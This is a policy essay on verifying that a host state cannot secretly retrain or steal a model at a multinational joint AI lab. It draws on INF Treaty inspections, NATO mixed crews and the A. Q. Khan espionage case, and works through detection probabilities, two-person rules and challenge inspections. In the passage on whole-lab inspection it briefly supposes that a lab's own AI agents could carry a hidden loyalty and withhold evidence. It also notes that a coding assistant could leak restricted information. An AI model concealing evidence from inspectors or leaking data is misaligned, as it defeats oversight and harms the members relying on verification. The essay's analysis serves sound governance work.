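The joint lab's own staff, as well as inspectors, could catch the host breaking the rules. Its engineers and administrators would come from all nine members, and the host would still have to work alongside them even if it turned away every inspector. This suggests a form of verification that requires few extra resources. The argument is that if nationals of rival members work side by side, no member can secretly train, alter or use a model, because a colleague from another member would notice and report it.

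The claim is almost certainly false if it means that exposure is guaranteed. Members could settle for the weaker claim that exposure is likely enough to deter the host.

The chance that foreign staff will notice depends on what the host is trying to do. Training a new frontier model would take most of the site's chips for weeks, along with teams to prepare data, fix crashes and replace failed parts. Foreign colleagues could hardly miss this. Altering the existing model might take only 500 chips for two days and three or four trusted people. Two servers are enough to run the model without logging its use.

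### Five steps from the act to the alarm

Suppose the host's intelligence service retrains the model over a weekend while an engineer from another member state is on duty. The members will learn of it through her only if five conditions hold. She has to be able to see the run, perhaps because she manages the queue of jobs waiting for chips. She has to recognise it, though it may look like any of the dozens of experiments in the same queue. She needs a way to report it to the lab or to her government, and whoever receives the report has to believe it. She also has to be safe from punishment, because she may keep quiet if she expects to lose her job or her visa.

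If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%. Nobody has measured the real chances, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the overall chance falls when several steps must all succeed.

Adding colleagues helps much less if they all see the same things. The table keeps the last four steps at 80% and varies the first, the chance that a colleague is in a position to see the run. In the last column, all ten colleagues rely on the same screen, so either all of them can see the run or none can.

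| Chance of being able to see the run | One colleague | Ten with separate views | Ten with the same view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 98% | 80% |
| 20% | 8% | 57% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | 19% | 5% |

Even a hundred colleagues with the same view could not do better than the figures in the last column, and the host has a lot of control over what they see. It can run the job in a room or under an account hidden from foreign staff. Members should therefore care more about where their nationals work in the lab than about how many it employs. Suppose they had five people in separate posts, covering job scheduling, networks, storage, power and building security. If each had an independent 20% chance of coming across a trace of the run, the chance of a successful report would be 35%, which is better than with ten people in one post.

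False alarms make true reports harder to believe. Suppose 400 foreign staff each have a 1% chance a year of honestly mistaking an innocent job for a secret one. The lab would get four false reports a year. If the host carried out a secret run once a decade, and colleagues had a 20% chance of exposing it, the lab would get one true report every 50 years and 200 false ones in the same period. A member might also invent a report to embarrass the host. The members' council would be right to doubt a report that came with no evidence, so staff need to be able to give inspectors something to check, such as a job number, a time or the name of a server.

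### Thirteen years outside a missile factory

American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants from 1988. The INF Treaty of 1987 required both states to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The treaty also let each side station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count this arrangement among the existing models that an AI treaty could draw on.

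The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, describes how American and Soviet inspectors monitored plants in each other's countries. On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the fence for up to 13 years, but they could not enter the plants.

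The Americans had to check that Votkinsk, which still assembled the SS-25 allowed by the treaty, was no longer assembling the banned SS-20. The two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The treaty therefore let the Americans weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and look inside eight missile canisters a year.

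If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year (an assumed figure) and one was an SS-20, opening eight at random would have given a 10% chance of finding it. With ten banned missiles among the 80, the chance would have been 67%. The low odds of finding a single missile were tolerable because one extra missile would hardly have changed the military balance, but a single hidden copy of a model's weights is a much bigger loss.

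The Soviet inspectors in Utah watched a working rocket-motor plant with a two-mile fence and 400 to 500 vehicles coming and going each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter, the inspectors' electronic equipment would not be ready for more than a year, so they began with a tape measure and a measuring rod. They were looking for cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the first stage of an American Pershing II missile.

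The worst dispute was over an American X-ray scanner for railcars called CargoScan. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans stored its tapes. On 1 March the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan a railcar that held a missile, and the Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready. The railcar sat in a building under American watch until 9 March, when the plant took it away. Two more railcars left unscanned that day.

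Peterson's team photographed the first railcar and had its canister opened. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the scanner was running by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in a treaty that mostly worked well.

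The inspections at Votkinsk worked well at all five steps. A missile is too big to leave a factory except through a gate, and the inspectors had a ruler, a scanner and the right to open canisters. They reported straight to their own government, with photographs and measurements as evidence. An annex to the treaty gave them the same personal inviolability as diplomats. They didn't need to find a banned missile to raise the alarm, because the refusal to allow a scan was enough.

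A joint lab's nearest equivalent to the factory gate is its outside network connection. Resident inspectors could watch the equipment that fingerprints traffic there, which would give them some chance of catching the removal of weights. From there they would not detect a model being retrained over a weekend, because the altered model need never leave the building. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that the two governments used satellites and exchanged data as well as posting people at gates. The American inspection agency had also carried out 452 shorter inspections by the time of one official count hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

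Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse, wrote that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres at Votkinsk. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave, were often refused, and always had an escort. Colonel George Connell, one of the first commanders, said he was "paid to be skeptical". Even so, The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports lasting friendships and several marriages between the two sides.

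Friendship between staff can help them settle disputes, but it can also make them less willing to report each other. In 1990 the American officers in charge served for a month or two at a time, which probably limited how attached they became, whether or not that was the purpose. A joint lab could rotate its inspectors in the same way, but not its engineers, who need years to learn the systems and work better when they get on with their colleagues.

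### A ship that no single nation could seize

In June 1962 the United States told its NATO allies that it was willing to join them in a fleet armed with about 200 nuclear missiles. Under the plan, which became known as the Multilateral Force, the allies would own, pay for, control and crew the ships together. The US State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* state that three nationalities on each ship should be enough to keep any one from predominating. President Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose of the force was to make West Germany less likely to press for its own nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1963).

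A mixed crew can stop anyone seizing a warship and its missiles by refusing to help, because sailing the ship and firing the missiles takes many people in different jobs. Unlike inspectors, the crew don't have to report anything or persuade anyone. In a data centre, one administrator with the right password may be able to take a model without anyone's help.

The lab can create the same dependence by requiring people from at least two members to approve every job that accesses the weights. It should also plan its shifts so that none is staffed entirely by host nationals. If half the staff came from the host and the lab filled five-person shifts at random, about 3% of shifts would have only host nationals, or about 34 shifts a year at three shifts a day.

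The US Navy tested a multinational crew on a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, from June 1964 to the end of 1965. The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* says that ten American officers and 164 American sailors served with men from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. On a typical watch, an Italian officer was in charge with a Dutch deputy, and a German steered. No nation was supposed to supply more than 40% of any department, though that limit can hardly have applied to the Americans, who made up about half the crew. The captain and second-in-command were American.

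By most accounts the trial went well. The captain, Thomas Fortson, came back from five months in the Mediterranean more convinced that mixed crewing was militarily feasible, according to a July 1965 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Priest (2005), in *'In Common Cause'*, also judges the trial a considerable success but finds inherent long-term disadvantages in mixed crewing.

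The trial could not show whether a mixed crew would prevent a seizure. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, said it was meant to show that men of different nations could handle a complex ship smoothly. The ship carried no Polaris missiles, the type meant for the fleet, and nobody staged an attempt to take it over. The crew could not have practised the rules for firing either, because the allies were still discussing who would control the missiles, as Britain's defence secretary told Parliament in June 1964 (Hansard 1964). A joint lab could stage a takeover attempt fairly cheaply. With the council's permission, a small team would try to retrain a model in secret, and the members would see whether anyone reported it.

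Washington did not trust its weapons to people alone. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The President and the Bomb, 2018) documents that the code locks for US weapons in Europe date from the same month as Washington's offer of the mixed fleet.

Mixed crews did not reassure the Soviet government either. Its January 1963 note (US State Department, *Aide-mémoire, January 10*) argues that "he commands the weapons who has them in his hands", regardless of the rules on paper. It wanted to deny troops from non-nuclear states even the brief access they might get during a change of guard. In April the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, added that West Germany would try to replace unanimous decisions with majority voting and so remove the American veto. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, replied that no government could use the force on its own, according to the US State Department's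 *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*.

In a conversation recorded in the National Security Archive, Rusk said that he would share the objection if he were Russian and did not know the real arrangements. The fleet never came into being. Instead, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the two powers agreed between 1964 and 1966 on terms that preserved the existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability.

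Mixed staff can reassure their own governments much more easily than they can reassure a government with no staff in the lab. A joint lab run by allies should not expect its foreign engineers to convince China that the model is under control. Those engineers also can't vouch for the host's other facilities. When British and American ministers discussed mixed crews for American land-based missiles in December 1964, Patrick Gordon Walker, the British Foreign Secretary, pointed out that one mixed wing could not control the rest (minutes in National Security Archive, 1964).

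### Inspectors who can read everything

A recent proposal would give rivals far more access than either Cold War precedent. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify limits on AI development with "whole-lab inspection", in which each would station inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read but not change messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question employees and examine the hardware.

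Governments could begin inspecting AI companies and looking for hidden projects without waiting for years of research into tamper-proof monitoring devices. AI companies already keep logs of experiments and computing jobs, and according to the article, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would only need permission to read these records. They could start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask what each one is for. To find hidden projects elsewhere, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, then check satellite images and electricity use.

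Whole-lab inspection greatly improves the first of the five steps, because the host can no longer limit what foreigners see by giving them dull jobs. Recognition is harder. If 1,000 staff each write 50 messages a day and each of 20 inspectors can read 500, the inspectors can read a fifth of the messages. The article suggests that AI agents could search the rest, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside. A joint lab should use outside agents, because its own might have a hidden loyalty to the host and fail to report evidence of it.

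Inspectors who depend on logs will also miss any work that nobody logged. On-site inspectors can catch some of it, for example by asking why a row of servers is hot when the log lists no work for it.

The article cites as precedent the American and Soviet inspectors who counted each other's warheads by hand at military bases. But at Votkinsk, where inspectors stayed permanently, they had to remain outside the factory. Whole-lab inspectors would work inside the lab and read the designers' mail. The precedent shows that rivals will accept foreign inspectors on their bases and at their factory gates, which is much less access than the proposal would require.

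### Whether rivals already know the secrets

Inspectors who see the whole lab might learn how to build the model, which is the obvious objection to letting them in. AI Frontiers argues that they would learn little their governments can't already get. Employees spread knowledge when they change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on company message boards. States can also bribe or coerce staff, break into networks and plant spyware in hardware. Anthropic's admission that no frontier developer can currently stop the most capable states supports this argument.

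Even if a state can steal the lab's secrets, its inspectors would learn more than its spies, and sooner. A spy gets fragments, often late, and can't ask the engineers what they mean, while an inspector gets the whole record, with an explanation, on the day it is written. If spies took six months on average to learn a new training method, inspection would shorten the time each method stays secret by up to six months. If open models caught up within three months, as they now do on average, the reduction might be closer to three months.

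The claim is also in some tension with the need for inspectors, because rivals who could already see everything would know whether the lab was cheating. But a rival could have stolen most of a lab's valuable methods and still be unable to verify its conduct, since a thief needs only a few of the best ideas and an inspector has to be confident that nothing else is going on. Part of the argument therefore survives, but inspectors must see much more than any thief has taken.

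The claim has two further weaknesses when applied to a joint lab. First, it is most convincing for companies with today's security, but the members would be paying for a site designed to keep out the spies that the claim assumes will get in. The better that site works, the larger the share of remaining leaks that will come from people with permission to be there. Second, the claim is about the United States and China, which have very capable intelligence services. A small member with a modest intelligence service would gain a great deal from reading every message in the lab.

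The members of a joint lab own its methods, so harm comes only if a member passes them on or uses them in a rival project of its own.

None of this applies to the weights. Read-only access would not protect them, because they are valuable to anyone who can read them. The proposal's list of messages, logs, code and computing records does not mention the weights, and the treaty should exclude them by name, along with any passwords or keys in the code.

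### Employees and inspectors

Employees and inspectors may see the same suspicious computing job, but they have different duties. An employee owes loyalty to the lab and has usually signed a promise to keep its secrets. The treaty may also forbid employees to take instructions from their own governments. An inspector must report to a government or to the common inspectorate.

If the treaty relied on employees to report to their own capitals, every foreign engineer would become an acknowledged informant. The host would then have a respectable reason to keep them away from sensitive work, and they would no longer see anything. If employees could report only to the lab's managers, their reports might go to a manager the host had appointed. Employees should instead report to the common inspectorate, which would have to pass serious reports to all nine members. The treaty would make this reporting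 part of their job, so they would still be serving the lab.

Someone who runs the job queue every day knows what an ordinary weekend looks like and may notice unusual activity. An inspector who arrives on Monday has the authority to open the records and the server room, but may not know where to start. Employees can tell inspectors what they noticed, so that inspectors know where to look for proof.

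*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes reports from insiders among ten ways to detect violations. It recommends legal protection, financial rewards, anonymous channels, and cooperation between countries to protect people who report across borders. Its model is a programme run by the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds.

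A joint lab would have no such penalties to share, so the members would have to fund rewards themselves. Even $83 million is less than a tenth of the projected cost of a leading training run. The members should pay only after inspectors have confirmed a report, or the fund will attract made-up reports.

Wasil and colleagues also write that a violator would respond by keeping the team small, and could physically or digitally block staff from contacting the inspectors. They propose regular in-person interviews. The inspectorate should interview everyone with access to the weights on the same schedule, so that anyone with something to report doesn't stand out. Interviewing each of 200 people for half an hour every three months would take 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one inspector's working time.

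The people most likely to know about a secret run are the host's own nationals who carry it out. If each of four people involved had only a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one did would be 19%. Ten foreign colleagues would do about as well if they all saw the same information and it had a 20% chance of revealing the run. But the host's nationals also risk more by reporting it, since they may go to prison for revealing state secrets, while a foreign engineer may lose a visa. The treaty should oblige the host to exempt reports to the inspectorate from its secrecy laws, and the other members should promise residence to anyone who has to leave because they made a report. A host that was already breaking the treaty might ignore the exemption, so the offer of residence probably matters more.

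A host can also remove the foreign staff who could report on it. An order like the American one of June 2026 would remove all of them in a day. The other members would no longer know what was happening inside the lab, but they would all know that the host had sent their people away. Moving one engineer off the job queue would attract much less attention. The lab should therefore have to notify all members within a day, and give its reason, whenever it removes a member's staff from a post where they can see the weights or the chips.

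## Whether the check outweighs the spying those staff make possible

Foreign engineers who can see the weights and the chips make it harder for the host to cheat, but their governments could also use them to steal. Before asking for such posts, member states should work out what the engineers could take and whether preventing some cheating is worth that risk.

### Weights and methods

Researchers can run experiments on the model without being able to copy its weights, so the lab can keep the weights from nearly all its staff. In a lab with 1,000 staff, perhaps 20 administrators would need the power to move the weights, and the lab could watch them closely.

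A joint lab can't keep its methods from its researchers, who need to know them to do their jobs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on weights to these methods and list 44 ways to steal them. Six weren't on the list for weights, mostly because people can pass on a method by talking about it or leaving it on a screen. For example, a spy might look over a researcher's shoulder or get a former employee to talk. The 20 experts they consulted considered spying through people highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

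Even the most valuable methods can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism, the idea behind most current language models, is simple enough that a spy could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

The researchers describe five levels of protection, matched to the same attackers as RAND's levels for protecting model weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level three, the lab divides research into formal compartments and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. Level four adds two-person access to the most sensitive methods, compulsory holidays and strict rules on foreign travel. At level five, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, and staff may have to live on site. Even at level four, the lab would struggle to detect an employee planted by a foreign state, so the compartments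 are meant to limit what that person can take.

Stolen weights are useful at once, while stolen methods can improve every later model, but only for a state with the chips, data and engineers to build one, or for a buyer that has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival with methods a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing to match the joint lab's model. If the lab's training run cost $1.1 billion, the rival would pay about $2 billion more than the lab did. Stealing the methods would save the rival less than that in practice, because researchers publish many of the improvements.

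### A. Q. Khan and Frits Veerman

Urenco, the joint uranium enrichment business of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, lost its methods to an insider in the 1970s. In May 1972 FDO, a Dutch research firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The three governments did not allow anyone from a fourth country to see confidential information unless their joint committee agreed. A British minister later told Parliament that nobody had asked the committee about Khan (Hansard, 1979).

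Albright explains in *Peddling Peril* how FDO got round the rule. The firm estimated that Khan would see only information below the level that needed the committee's approval, and his supporters said he wanted to settle in the West. The BVD, the Dutch security service, checked his background and found nothing suspicious. Khan was cleared only for low-level Dutch information, but his colleagues liked him and ignored the limit.

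*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, with the consent of his employer, FDO, but without clearance. Workers often saw him walking through with a notebook and did not find it unusual, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered his help. Later that year he spent 16 days, unsupervised, with secret German centrifuge designs he was assigned to translate. He also took packets of classified drawings home. A secret Dutch report from 1979, quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

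Some people did notice signs of Khan's spying. In 1974 an employee of Urenco's Dutch partner discovered that Khan had been making inquiries at its suppliers. He wondered whether FDO had its own centrifuge project, and espionage didn't occur to him. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO who worked closely with Khan, had better evidence, because in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home.

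The Dutch interior ministry later reconstructed what Veerman did about it (Ministerie van BZK, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman*, 2021). In 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. He rang again when nothing seemed to happen. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew the manager and Khan got on well. He made his first specific report in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left the country. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his managers while Khan still worked at FDO, but the official investigations settled on the later date.

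The government had heard other people's suspicions sooner. In the autumn of 1975, officials from Urenco's Dutch partner overheard Khan asking suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel, and the partner's security staff told the economics ministry. FDO moved him to less sensitive work, and the BVD followed him but found no clear evidence of spying. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, later said Washington had asked the Dutch to watch Khan and not to act. Albright doubts this, because the CIA's station chief in the Netherlands in 1975 said he hadn't known Khan's name.

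The Dutch government did not tell Britain or West Germany, although the treaty required it to. After stories in the press, Britain asked for a full report in April 1979 and received one in confidence that October. The public did not get the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) until December 2005. By then Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, and Khan's network had supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and probably North Korea.

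In 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret equipment. By Veerman's account, a director said it would be better to burn the letter. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he left in July 1978. Ministerie van BZK's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022) reports that the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found in 2020 that his warnings had plausibly led to his dismissal. The ministry found no evidence that the government itself had harmed him, and paid no compensation.

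Such treatment is still common. The same authority, Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2026), says that nine in ten whistleblowers report being disadvantaged by their employer in some way. People who have suffered for speaking up may be more likely to contact the authority, so the figure for all whistleblowers could be lower. A joint lab should still assume its staff know that people who speak up often suffer for it.

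Veerman gave his warnings to a company and a government that would both have been embarrassed if the case became public. A British or German colleague could have told a second government, which is a good argument for mixed staff. But that might not have been enough, since Veerman's biographer doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, and thinks better intelligence work would have had a stronger chance. Members also can't judge from one famous failure how often colleagues catch spies, because spies who are caught early rarely become famous.

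### The balance

Members can compare the two risks using five quantities. Let *c* be the chance that the host or another member cheats in a given year, *d* the share of that cheating that rival staff prevent, and *H* the harm that cheating would do. Let *s* be the amount the staff add to the yearly chance of theft, and *L* the harm a theft would do. The staff are worth having if *c* × *d* × *H* is greater than *s* × *L*.

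Suppose *c* is 5%, *d* is 60% and *s* is 1%. Each year, the staff then reduce the expected harm from cheating by 3% of *H* and add 1% of *L* in expected harm from theft. They are worth having unless a theft would do more than three times as much harm as cheating.

| Assumptions | *c* | *d* | *s* | Most harm a theft can do before the staff stop being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 5% | 60% | 1% | 3 times the harm of cheating |
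| Cheating is less likely | 1% | 60% | 1% | 0.6 times |
| Staff prevent less of it | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1 times |
| Theft is more likely | 5% | 60% | 3% | 1 times |
| Theft is less likely | 5% | 60% | 0.2% | 15 times |
| Everything favours excluding the staff | 1% | 20% | 3% | 0.07 times |
| Everything favours having them | 10% | 80% | 0.2% | 40 times |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 600, and nobody can rule out either, because all the numbers are guesses. There is no record of how often hosts of joint AI labs cheat, and nobody knows how often insiders steal, because those who succeed may never get caught. Staged takeover attempts would at least let the lab estimate *d*. *H* and *L* have no natural unit, but members only need to judge which is worse and by roughly how much.

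The formula is still useful for finding mistakes in an argument. Advocates of mixed staff might credit them with preventing cheating that another check would have stopped. If inspectors and logs already prevent half of all cheating, and foreign staff prevent 60% of the rest, then *d* is 30% and the staff are worth having only if a theft would do less than 1.5 times the harm of cheating. Opponents can make a similar mistake by blaming the staff for thefts that hackers would have carried out without them.

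Members will also disagree about *H* and *L* for selfish reasons. A host that might want to cheat has little to gain from being watched, so it will see *H* as close to zero and almost any risk of theft as too high. A member that hopes to use the lab's methods in its own project will play down *L*. The treaty should therefore fix the number and type of posts, as well as the access rules, before the members choose a host.

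### How many people the check needs

Each additional person adds to the risk of theft, while the benefit levels off once enough people are watching. Suppose that each foreign employee has a separate view of the lab and an 8% chance of exposing a secret run, the figure for one colleague with a 20% chance of seeing it. Suppose also that the members can stop every run that someone exposes, that each employee adds 0.05% a year to the risk of theft, and that a theft does twice the harm of cheating. With *c* at 5%, the balance looks like this:

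| Foreign staff with separate views | Cheating prevented | Added risk of theft a year | Net gain a year, as a share of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 57% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 40 | 97% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 99% | 2.5% | −0.1% |

The best number of foreign staff here is a little under 20, and beyond about 50 they do more harm than good. A real lab may have fewer than 20 posts with separate views of its work, so the benefit could level off sooner. The exact numbers are guesses, but a lab that wants to employ hundreds of foreign researchers has to justify most of them by the quality of their research.

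### Posts that show more and give away less

The lab can improve the balance by changing what each role involves. An employee who monitors the chips needs to see which jobs are running, who started them and how much computing they use, but doesn't need to be able to copy weights. The lab can show this information on a screen that doesn't allow downloads, and keep the administrators' tools on other machines.

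This works less well for methods, because people remember what they read. The lab's own AI systems are another weak point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal information its users have no permission to see. The lab should apply the same limits to its AI assistants as to the people who use them, and log staff questions and the models' answers.

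The rule that people from two members must approve any job that accesses the weights should also cover other sensitive acts, such as changing the monitoring software. If each approver independently has a 1% chance a year of being willing to steal, the chance that both are willing is 0.01%. Two approvers from the same member would give much less protection, because one government could order both to cooperate. A similar rule would have put a second person in the room during Khan's 16 days with the German designs.

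The main danger is that the second person approves everything without looking. The lab can test for this by planting fake requests that a careful colleague would refuse. If staff refused 150 out of 200 such requests in a year, the members would have evidence that the rule stops about 75% of obvious violations, give or take six percentage points. A skilled cheat would disguise the request better, so the rule would stop a smaller share of real violations.

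Rotation makes it harder to sustain a long deception, because a replacement may notice what the usual operator has been hiding. It can also help a thief, because a researcher who spends a year in each of five teams learns the methods of all five. The lab could require administrators to take two weeks off at a time while someone from another member state does their job, but keep researchers in their own compartments.

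Staff in separate compartments can't check each other's work because they can't see it, so the lab should separate research from inspection. Researchers would know their own team's methods in depth but see little of the rest of the lab. Inspectors would see every team's use of chips, data and staff time, but not the methods themselves unless something looked wrong. An inspector could then ask why a team of four needed 500 chips over a weekend without knowing how the team trains its models. Nobody should do both jobs, or move straight from inspecting the lab to working on a national AI project.

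Suppose stolen weights would do five times the harm of cheating, and stolen methods a fifth of it. Foreign staff with access to both might add 1 percentage point a year to the risk of losing the weights and 10 points to the risk of losing methods. The expected loss would be 7% of *H* a year, more than twice the 3% the staff save. If careful job design cut the added risk to the weights to 0.1 points, the loss would fall to 2.5%, and the staff would just be worth having. On these guesses, members can tolerate a fairly high risk of losing methods, but only if the weights are very well protected.

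### Collusion, careless friends and lost talent

Two rivals might work together to get round the two-person rule. If the lab chose two of the nine members at random to approve each sensitive act, and three of the nine were secretly cooperating, the chance that both approvers came from those three would be about 8%. If the Five Eyes partners in Forethought's list of founders were willing to cover for each other, the chance would be 28%. The lab could require one approver from the Five Eyes and one from outside it. It should also choose the second approver only after the first has made the request, or conspirators could wait until they were on duty together.

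Rivals also have good reasons not to trust each other with such a plan, because a government that received the proposal could report it and embarrass the other side. This risk gives some protection against collusion between adversaries, but very little between close allies.

A second objection is that a friendly state may leak more than a hostile one. The Netherlands helped Pakistan without meaning to, by letting a contractor judge whether its own employee needed approval and then keeping quiet when things went wrong. The number of staff also matters. If 20 staff from rival states each added 0.05% a year to the risk of theft, and 200 from friendly states each added 0.01%, the friendly staff would account for twice as much of the risk.

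This is a stronger reason to apply the same rules to everyone, including the host's own nationals and contractors, than to admit rivals freely. Urenco's joint committee concluded in 1979 that its security rules were adequate in principle and agreed to monitor more closely whether the three countries followed them. A joint lab needs that monitoring from its first day. The common inspectorate, not the employer, should decide whether someone from a non-member state needs approval. A member that discovers a breach should have to tell all the others within three days.

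The third objection is that the lab would lose many of its best researchers if it kept foreigners out. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them are American citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer than 70%, but no lab could easily replace even half that share of its researchers. A joint lab would also have to explain to a member state why its citizens couldn't work on a model it had paid for.

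The lab can avoid most of this loss by barring people from particular posts rather than from the whole lab. Just Security proposes light checks for most staff, a closer look at the foreign contacts of those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and the strictest vetting for the few who could move the weights or switch off safeguards. A researcher who failed the strictest check could still do useful work elsewhere in the lab. The article suggests that government help with vetting in the United States could reduce friction with state employment law, which can require an employer to show candidates the reports it commissions on them.

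Checks at hiring are not enough, however. The BVD found nothing against Khan in 1972, and by his own account he decided to help Pakistan only after India's nuclear test two years later. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him earlier, but either way, the single check did not stop him. The lab should repeat its checks every year for anyone who can reach the weights, and again whenever relations between that person's country and another member turn hostile.

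## What happens when an inspection is refused or a member leaves

When two members fall out, the lab will find reasons to delay one member's inspectors, and some of those reasons will be valid. The treaty should list the acceptable reasons, let someone other than the host judge whether they apply, and set deadlines short enough that the lab can't use a delay as a refusal.

The lab should be able to refuse a request outright only when it falls outside the treaty's list of questions. Other problems call for a narrower response.

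| Problem | What the lab may do | What it owes the member |
|---|---|---|
| The request is outside the treaty's list | Refuse it | Written reasons within 12 hours |
| It asks for more access than the question needs | Offer less access | A test that answers the same question |
| The test could harm people outside the lab | Wait until isolated machines are ready | A date within seven days |
| The lab is dealing with a break-in | Close the affected area for up to 72 hours | Access to the rest of the site |
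| An inspector fails vetting | Turn that person away | Entry for a replacement the next day |
| The records show another member's classified questions | Hide those records | A summary by a common inspector |

The table does not list the host's national security as a ground for refusal, because a host could cite it against any inspection, especially one into its own intelligence service. A training run in progress is not a valid ground either, since inspectors can read logs without interrupting it.

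A single refusal is weak evidence of cheating, because honest labs have secrets too. If there is a 5% chance that the host is cheating, and a cheating host would block half of all requests while an honest one would block 5%, one refusal raises the chance of cheating to about 34%. The member then proposes sending a common inspector in its place. If a cheating host would also refuse this 80% of the time, and an honest one 10%, a second refusal raises the chance to 81%. These numbers are guesses, but an honest host can usually accept a neutral substitute, so the second refusal raises suspicion much more than the first.

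### How a state demands a chemical weapons inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The accused state must allow it. The accuser can first ask for an explanation, which the accused state must provide within ten days, but it can also demand an inspection without asking for one.

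Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state sends its request and the grounds for its concern to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to its 41-member Executive Council. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all council members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Preparations continue in the meantime, and the inspection goes ahead if the council does nothing.

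In a lab with nine members, blocking an inspection would take seven votes, which is three quarters of all members rounded up. The requesting member and the host are excluded, so all seven of the others would have to vote to block, and the inspection would go ahead if even one of them supported it. If each of the seven were equally likely to support either side, they would block fewer than 1% of requests. If a request instead needed approval from a majority of the seven, it would fail half the time.

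This works only if every member has one vote. Forethought's draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could use its 52% of the votes to block any measure against itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border, then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The team can't include nationals of the accusing or accused state. The accused state may cover equipment, log off computers or have inspectors pick a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. If it gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. The inspectors' report records how far the state cooperated.

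### Why no state has asked for one

No state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reported in February 2026 that this was still true.

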